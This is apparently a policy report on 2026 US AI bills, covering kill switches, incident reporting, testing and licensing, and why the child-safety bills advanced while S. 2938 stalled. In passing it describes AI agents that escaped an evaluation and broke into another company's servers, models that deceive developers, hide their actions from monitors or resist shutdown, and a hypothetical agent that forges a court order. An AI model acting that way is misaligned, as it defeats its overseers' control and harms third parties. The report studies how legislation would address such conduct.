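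The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and developed it with more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut it down entirely. They would also have 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. These include a loss of control, a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage.

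All these duties apply even to a company that has done nothing dishonest, and most of the incidents involve an AI system acting against its developer or operator. They are loss-of-control provisions under this report's test, and they go further than those in S. 2938. Stuart Russell asked Hawley and Blumenthal for a mandatory kill switch in July 2023, but the first bill to include one came three years later, from different sponsors.

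Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the department could order the company to limit or shut down the system. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to the Secretary would not suspend the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company at the revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue in 25 days. Other breaches could cost up to $2 million a day. These figures are maximums, whereas S. 2938 sets only a minimum, so a lenient official could impose a smaller penalty under Lieu's bill. The bill also exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information requests, which addresses one of Coyle's objections to S. 2938.

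The bill's biggest weakness is that it counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Without an exception, companies would have to report every successful test, and some would run fewer of them. But the exception may exclude the incident that drew attention to the bill, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. The government could reply that red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, and that someone else's servers are clearly not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a good lawyer would argue that the whole episode was a test. California's exemption is better drafted because it depends on the test's purpose.

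The bill's coverage is also a problem, because its definition of a covered company depends on technology that the company sells to others, and one of the models in the July attack was unreleased. The department could widen the definition by rule and must review it every year. A shutdown switch would also do little to stop a copy of the model running on a stranger's computer, or a model whose weights the developer had published.

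AI safety groups supported the bill anyway. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, addressed concerns about slowing progress by saying, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

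### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. Like Blackburn's draft, it was very long, at 269 pages, with titles on jobs, education and cybersecurity. Its provisions on frontier models would write the states' approach into federal law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, including in decisions about internal use. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger, and would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also protect whistleblowers.

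The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists 14 key terms that the draft defines, and neither loss of control nor scheming is among them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident also left out models that use deceptive techniques to evade their developers' controls or monitoring, which both state laws include. In the draft's favour, an incident could count without anyone being hurt.

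That omission mattered more because the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that these could include three state laws on frontier developers. If a model falsified its logs to hide what it was doing and nobody was hurt, California might require a report, but the federal draft might not have required one. California's rule could also have been suspended until 2029 or later. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override made it worse than no law. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

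The draft also relied on private auditors, which it called independent verification organisations. The Commerce Department would license them, and each large developer would have to hire one. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this model, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI moves faster than any law, so a competitive market of verifiers would work better than fixed rules. But competition could also weaken audits, because a developer choosing its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. The draft would let the government revoke the licences of auditors that lacked independence, but it would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. S. 2938 avoids the problem of developers choosing their auditors by having the government do the testing.

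On 23 July, the day Lieu introduced his bill, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their seven-week-old draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The July text counted a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident, which fixed the draft's worst omission on loss of control. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

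Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. He had not formally joined the new version by early December, although she said they were still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place and let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, but has no binding federal safety standards. Neither version has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act was one of them.

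### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a much more drastic bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get the department's approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would also work with the State Department towards an international ban, which the MIRI writer had found missing from S. 2938.

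Sanders fits this report's definition of a populist legislator at least as well as Hawley does, and he used the same evidence. He told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be "irresponsible" to let them make their products more advanced (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A week later, Hawley treated similar admissions as a reason to make the companies pay, whereas Sanders wanted to stop the work, which is closer to what the most worried researchers want.

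The weakness of the Sanders–Casar bill is that it would also ban a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Current models can already deceive humans, so that capacity is a poor warning sign of superintelligence. Read literally, the clause could outlaw chatbots that millions of people use, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. S. 2938 is more careful. It requires a superintelligence to have three characteristics at once, and it limits scheming to deceiving the people who design or operate the system. The Sanders–Casar bill could adopt both limits.

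Steinhauser, who had praised the Kill Switch Act and the model-testing provisions in Blackburn's draft, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The bill also had no chance of White House support. Earlier that week, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever won superintelligence would win. The bill had no number when its sponsors announced it and had not become law by December.

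### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Reuters report, describes Senate leaders' attempt to write their own bill in September. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court, and the bill would have overridden state AI laws. Cruz described its subject as biological and nuclear threats. A clause limited to those would mostly address misuse, so by this account the Senate's mainstream negotiators were about to leave out loss of control. The talks stalled later that month, before the negotiators had published any text. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills,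 according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Two stronger proposals came out in the first week of December. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December. In September he had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and proposed putting independent monitors inside the companies. His bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, a power that several reporters wrongly thought S. 2938 contained. Independent verification organisations, not government staff, would evaluate the models.

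Hashim and colleagues think the licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The department lifted the controls later that month. A licensing law would at least give companies and the public a known procedure in place of improvised orders.

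House Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and House Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, after an outline in November. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

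Testing before internal use would close the gap in S. 2938 that worries researchers most. It resembles the embedded evaluations that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research proposed to Hawley's subcommittee in September. The draft also addresses a concern raised by Daniel Kokotajlo, who told the same hearing that companies may soon hand AI research over to AI. Under the draft, the government could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use this to ban fully automated AI research. No other bill discussed here would directly restrict a company's use of AI to build better AI.

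The draft's main problem is that most of it would take effect too slowly. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress moved quickly and passed the bill in mid-2027, they would begin at the end of 2028, by which time Kokotajlo thinks AI research may already be fully automated.

The two Democratic sponsors talked about losing control more readily than Maloy, their Republican colleague. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Beyer referred to recent AI incidents and experts' warnings. Maloy said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use, and welcomed the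 room the bill leaves for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Her statement would suit a law on almost any risky product. Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn had also played down loss of control in their announcements, and Maloy's wording suggests that legislators who aren't populists do so too.

### S. 2938 beside the other measures

The table compares S. 2938 with each alternative. The third column covers duties and powers that S. 2938 lacks.

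| Measure | Where S. 2938 is more explicit or stronger | Where S. 2938 is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (state laws) | Defines loss of control and scheming, even if nobody is hurt; the government tests models | No incident reports; no duty to plan for the risks of internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Has no exception for tests; counts attempts; sets a minimum fine | No compulsory off switch or shutdown orders; looser definition of loss of control |
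| Great American AI Act draft | Defines loss of control and scheming | No incident reports, safety frameworks or whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government does the testing itself | No power to block a dangerous model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Describes dangerous behaviour in more detail | Asks officials to study superintelligence but bans nothing on account of it |
| MONITOR Act | The government does the testing itself | No approval needed to release a model |
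| SAFE AI Act draft | Main duties begin at once | No safety standards, no testing before internal use, no limits on automated research |

Hawley and Blumenthal described loss of control before any of the federal sponsors in the table, and more explicitly than most of the others. But their bill, S. 2938, would only let officials test a dangerous model and write a report, while every federal proposal in the table except the Great American AI Act draft would let them stop it. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the July break-in made stronger measures easier to propose. Hawley and Blumenthal could have revised S. 2938 after July, but in their September letter they asked Congress to vote on it.

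The liability bills in the table below come from several kinds of sponsor. The evidence therefore does not support the view that populists respond to warnings about loss of control by calling for lawsuits while everyone else regulates.

| Bill | Sponsors | What makes the company liable | Liability alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin and Hawley | Harm from a defective AI system | Almost entirely |
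| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Murphy | Hacking by an AI agent | Yes |
| Trahan's October 2026 proposal | Trahan | Harm to third parties | Apparently |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy | A model's unintended actions against third parties | No, it also has standards, tests and emergency orders |

Durbin, who led the AI LEAD Act, and Trahan are both mainstream Democrats. Like Hawley, Trahan has offered one bill on testing and oversight and another on lawsuits. The main difference is in what triggers liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act applies to hacking, whoever or whatever started it, while the SAFE rule applies to actions that nobody intended, which is very close to the definition of misalignment.

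Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent, told only to cut costs, invents a court order to frighten a small supplier into lowering its prices. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not apply because nobody has broken into a computer. The supplier would have a good claim under the SAFE rule, because the developer is unlikely to argue that it intended the agent to forge a court order. The rule could also catch ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot misquoting a price, so a committee would need to decide how serious the harm must be. But it shows that a liability clause can be based on an AI system's own conduct, which neither of Hawley's liability bills quite does.

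## Why the child-safety provisions moved further

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act a month after S. 2938. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously about six months later. In mid-September 2026, almost a year after introducing S. 2938, the two senators were still asking for a vote on it. One explanation is that Congress resisted the warning about loss of control. Critics of AI populism suspect that the sponsors never pushed the warning very hard. Some safety advocates think the difference in the bills' progress matters less than it seems, because child-safety laws restrain the same companies.

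### Congress as the obstacle

The senators themselves criticized Congress in their September letter asking for a vote on S. 2938, warning that it "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer", as Solender reported.

The Republican leaders' answers support them. Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Senate majority whip, said he saw no proposal ready for a vote and cited the short time left and other priorities. Several Republican senators said they did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day, although employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had spent the previous week warning of existential risk.

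About two weeks later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, Hawley's partner on the layoffs bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the IRS, so the objection was probably to the bill's subject rather than to Warner.

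The timing weakens this explanation. The leaders gave these answers after S. 2938 had waited almost a year, when they were turning away AI bills of every kind. Hawley's own pitch was also mild by then. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". That makes it hard to argue that Congress suppressed a grave warning.

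### What Hawley put first

In *AI populism's safety problem*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Shakeel Hashim called AI safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He cited the policy writer Anton Leicht's point that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies. His example was the moratorium on new data centres that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed in the spring of 2026. Sanders talked at length about existential risk. Ocasio-Cortez used the word too, but for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

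Much of the evidence about legislators on the right comes from Hawley. On 26 February 2026 an interviewer from the magazine Compact asked him to name the greatest risks from AI. He replied that people in the audience knew far more than he did about the technical and national security risks, and that his focus was working people. He ranked job losses first. He also said that his constituents constantly asked whether data centres would raise their electricity bills, and that parents were frightened of what a chatbot might tell their children to do. When the interviewer asked about policy, Hawley began with a ban on AI companions for minors, which he called the "lower hanging fruit".

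A month earlier, he had been just as open about the politics, naming electricity rates and chatbot harms to children in Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) as two populist issues that Republicans should rally around. Axios described him as a possible 2028 presidential candidate and listed his proposals on copyright, layoffs, China and minors, but did not mention S. 2938.

A senator can hold only so many hearings and ask colleagues for only so many favours. On this view, Hawley used his on causes that already had voter support, while loss of control, which most needed a champion, received little beyond a bill.

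That may fairly describe his first year with S. 2938, but it does not explain why the child-safety provisions moved further. The layoffs bill addressed the danger he ranked first, and no committee has voted on it. By September 2026 he was using his letters and his subcommittee to address rogue agents, and S. 2938 still had not moved. If a sponsor's attention decided which bills advance, the layoffs bill should have done at least as well as the child-safety provisions.

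### Child safety as a way in

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* makes the most developed case for treating child safety and frontier safety as one cause. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, compared chatbots to car seats, which have to pass tests before sale. He thought that requiring companies to look for what their products do wrong before release would have benefits well beyond children. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, likewise preferred safety by design because it also guards against risks nobody has thought of yet.

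Weiss thought the children's issue had brought safety into a debate that had been about beating China. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, said people feel the everyday harms now, but added, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

A company has one legal department and, usually, one process for deciding whether a model is fit to release. A law that required it to test whether its models encourage suicide would give it staff and habits it could also use to test for deception. The threat of lawsuits has a similar effect, because a company that fears a jury will probably be more careful about everything.

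This depends on the law requiring tests, and the GUARD Act does not require any. Weiss had wanted compulsory safety audits in a California bill, but legislators removed them and Governor Newsom vetoed the weaker version. Under the GUARD Act, a company could check its users' ages, shut minors out of its companion app, and train its next frontier model as before. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he worried about a patchwork of laws that each target a different risk. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing that cover children's safety as one risk among several.

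Leicht argued in *The Flood* that the alliance, though good at stopping bad bills, may also stop useful ones, because child-safety groups, unions and populists would never give up state laws in exchange for a narrow frontier-safety law. His example was the Great American AI Act, published by Obernolte and Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had backed S. 2938, ran advertisements against Trahan because the draft would override state laws. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht conceded that the draft was probably never going to pass.

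*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* raises a different objection, that taking up other causes makes warnings about AI less credible. It gives the example of an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth and also campaigns on zoning, which leads people to doubt the warning. The comparison fits some of the causes in Blackburn's draft, such as electricity bills, but it fits chatbots that encourage suicide less well, because such a chatbot may itself be misaligned.

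### Two committees

Committee jurisdiction helps explain the difference, but probably not all of it, because sponsors can influence a bill's referral by how they draft it. The GUARD Act, reproduced in AGORA's *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025), would add a chapter to the federal criminal code, so it went to Judiciary, where Hawley and Blumenthal both sit. S. 2938 went to Commerce, where neither does. It would have had a better chance of reaching Judiciary if it had created crimes.

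But on 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved four child-safety measures by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The table compares two of them with the populist sponsors' bills.

| Bill | Harm that triggers it | Senate committee | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Minors | Judiciary | Approved, April 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Several | Judiciary | None recorded |
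| S. 2367 (data and copyright) | Company misconduct | Judiciary | None recorded |
| S. 3108 (layoffs) | Jobs and economy | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | None recorded |
| S. 2938 | Several, including frontier misalignment | Commerce | None recorded |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Minors | Commerce | Approved, August 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Minors | Commerce | Approved, August 2026 |

A bill's subject predicts the outcome here better than its committee does. Judiciary did not act on the AI LEAD Act or S. 2367, although Hawley and his Democratic partners on both bills are members. It was willing to act on subjects other than children, since in June it approved a bill on unauthorised deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Bills labelled as child safety can also divide a committee. On the same day in August, Commerce split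 15 to 13 along party lines over age checks for pornography sites, and it will have to vote again because too few senators attended.

Jurisdiction probably still mattered because Cruz, who chairs Commerce, had little reason to make room for Hawley's bill while working on his own. Cruz wrote the CHATBOT Act with three colleagues, and by September he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on a frontier bill. He told Roll Call that his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup, but wondered whether the parties could agree.

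### Parents in the room

People respond more strongly to a named victim than to a statistic, and the supporters of the children's bills had names and photographs of victims. Hawley told Axios that talking to parents and seeing the chats "convinced me, to my core" that Congress had to act.

The parents also influenced senators who were less inclined to regulate. They rallied in May 2026, and Legis1, a site that covers Congress, credits the rally with prompting Cruz to promise publicly that his committee would advance the bills. He kept the promise in August. Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026) describes parents at that markup holding placards that showed their dead children. Cruz thanked them and mentioned his two daughters. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026), published by Senator Blackburn's office, the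 two sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act called the vote a victory for "the courageous families who refused to give up".

Nobody could fill a hearing room that way for S. 2938. The victim of the July break-in was a company that hosts AI models, and the deaths that safety researchers fear have not happened. Solender pointed out that Congress rarely passes large bipartisan laws and does so after crises, as it did on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack of 6 January 2021. The rogue agents of 2026 prompted a number of bills but no comparable law.

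Parents' grief only partly explains why these provisions moved further, since it has led to committee action more reliably than to law. The Senate passed an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in the last Congress, but the bill stalled in the House. In March 2026 a House committee approved a version without the duty of care that the parents most wanted, according to The Washington Times (2026).

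### Money, and the odds against any bill

The industry had plenty of money to spend against regulation. Transformer reported that Innovation Council Action, a new group with the blessing of Trump's adviser David Sacks, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms. Leicht noted that Alex Bores, a candidate known for his work on AI safety, lost a New York primary despite $19 million in spending to support him. Leicht thought the election spending mainly frightened politicians away from the subject, with congressional leaders encouraging members to take no position on AI.

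None of these reports identifies S. 2938 as a target, and companies fought the children's bills too. NetChoice opposed the GUARD Act up to the day of the vote. Liu reported that Blackburn said at the August markup that Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act "in spite of all the money that they have". Lobbying cannot explain the gap unless the industry cared much more about S. 2938 than about the children's bills.

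The child-safety provisions may well have moved further because companies had less to lose from them. A company can give up teenage companion users without touching its main business, and Hawley told Compact that one major AI company had voluntarily blocked minors from its chatbots after his hearing. Handing model weights to the government would be a much larger concession. Companies have also tried to join the campaign for children's safety. According to Transformer, OpenAI funded a coalition on children's AI safety, and some child-safety groups left it when they found out. Companies had no need to do the same with compulsory testing by the Department of Energy, because there was hardly any movement for it.

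The simplest explanation for S. 2938's lack of a committee vote is that most bills fail, with only a few in every hundred becoming law in a typical Congress. Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill against price-fixing algorithms in January 2025, and a year later a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed it as "Introduced". Suppose that 90 per cent of bills get no committee vote when nobody opposes them, and 99 per cent get none when party leaders do. An opposed bill is then only 1.1 times as likely as an unopposed one to go without a vote, so the lack of a vote is very weak evidence that anyone blocked S. 2938. The GUARD Act's success is the outcome that needs explaining.

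### What the White House wanted

President Trump's policy made it easier for Republicans to support child safety than frontier regulation. His December 2025 executive order targeted state AI laws, but it directed the officials drafting a national standard not to propose overriding those on child safety. It made no such exception for laws on frontier models.

The national framework that the White House published on 20 March 2026 kept the same distinction, as Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) shows. Child protection was the first of its seven parts. The White House called on Congress to require age checks, give parents control over privacy and screen time, and make platforms reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

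The framework covered frontier models under the heading of communities, alongside electricity bills and help for small businesses. It recommended that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand the models and plan for the dangers in consultation with developers. It did not propose compulsory tests, and it opposed any new federal rule-making body for AI. It also recommended that states not regulate AI development, which would threaten the California and New York laws, but the framework does not bind Congress.

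S. 2938 could technically meet the objection to new regulators because it gives the work to an existing department, but compelling companies to hand over their models would conflict with the wish for light regulation. The GUARD Act did not fully match the White House framework either, since the White House would accept a parent's word for a child's age, while the act gives parents no say over AI companions. Cruz's CHATBOT Act, with its family accounts and parental consent, is much closer to the framework.

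In 2026 a Republican could vote for a child-safety bill while disagreeing with the president only about details, if at all, but a vote for compulsory testing defied him. By September, Trump was calling the danger of an AI takeover a hoax and had also written that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to Roll Call. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to lead.

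President Trump's preferences cannot be the whole cause, since the Senate gave the Kids Online Safety Act 91 votes before he returned to office. *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay in the magazine Dispatches, argues that Trump was instead adopting the public's strongest complaints before the midterms.

### What voters worry about

Polls show broad support for both child-safety and loss-of-control rules, but much stronger feeling about child safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, surveyed 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 and published the results with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In what appears to be the same survey, 73 per cent favoured protecting children from manipulative AI and 69 per cent favoured banning superintelligence until it is proven safe, according to the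 website AI Productivity. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about three points, so the two results are nearly tied.

The wording inflates support for both causes, since few people will choose a statement in favour of manipulating children or rushing out an unsafe superintelligence. A poll cited by Transformer in late 2025 has the same problem. It found that 90 per cent of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector, but it did not measure whether they would also put it ahead of preventing loss of control.

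Surveys that measure strength of concern give different results. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in the foundation's research, below jobs and relationships. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100, according to the same post.

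These figures cover whole populations, some of them outside the United States, and do not separate Republicans from other voters. Republican senators care most about Republican voters, so the polls are only indirect evidence of what moved the party's votes. Activists on the right do worry about both kinds of harm. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, sorted the AI sceptics' concerns into "two big buckets", one for acute harms and the other for existential and long-term threats. But Hawley's account of what Missouri families ask him about includes only acute harms, and a senator who hears about electricity bills every week and almost never about superintelligence does not need a poll to decide which concerns to put first.

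### How rare the subject is in law

Lawmakers of every kind seldom write about an AI system's own goals. The natural way to measure this is with databases that classify laws by risk, but these are still rough. AGORA tags each document by theme, but in early 2026 a second editor had not yet checked its tags for S. 2938, and its tags for the GUARD Act were unfinished. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have mapped AI laws and policies onto their AI Risk Repository, which has a separate category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones.

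A simple count of tags would still exaggerate how much law there is on the subject, because a document is tagged if it touches on a risk even briefly. Blackburn's draft would count as a loss-of-control bill because of a single title. Other lists group bills by whom they restrict. Steptoe put Klobuchar's pricing bill under "Restrictions on Developers", next to a bill by Hawley to cut American AI ties with China, though neither bill concerns misalignment.

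Only one of the six AI bills that Hawley introduced with a Democratic partner between June 2023 and November 2025, S. 2938, has a clause that mentions loss of control. The four measures that Commerce approved in August concern platforms, chatbots and toys that children use. The Great American AI Act, which had mainstream sponsors, did not define loss of control either, so the populists' neglect of the subject was ordinary.

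### A family group signs on

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about AI safety (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Most of the organisations were AI safety groups, consumer groups or progressive campaigns, but one was the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family life. Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project, which had worked on the children's bills, signed too.

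The letter uses the safety researchers' own terms, including "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." The signatories complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, more examination of models before internal use or release, and freedom for states to go further. They called these the minimum and listed extra rules on children's chatbots among other measures that deserved attention.

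This is the best evidence that work on child safety can bring people to the larger problem. The evidence is limited because the Institute for Family Studies does not speak for conservative family groups in general, and signing a letter takes much less effort than lobbying Republican senators for a year. The signatories also did not ask for a vote on S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which fell short of their minimum because it sets no safety standard.
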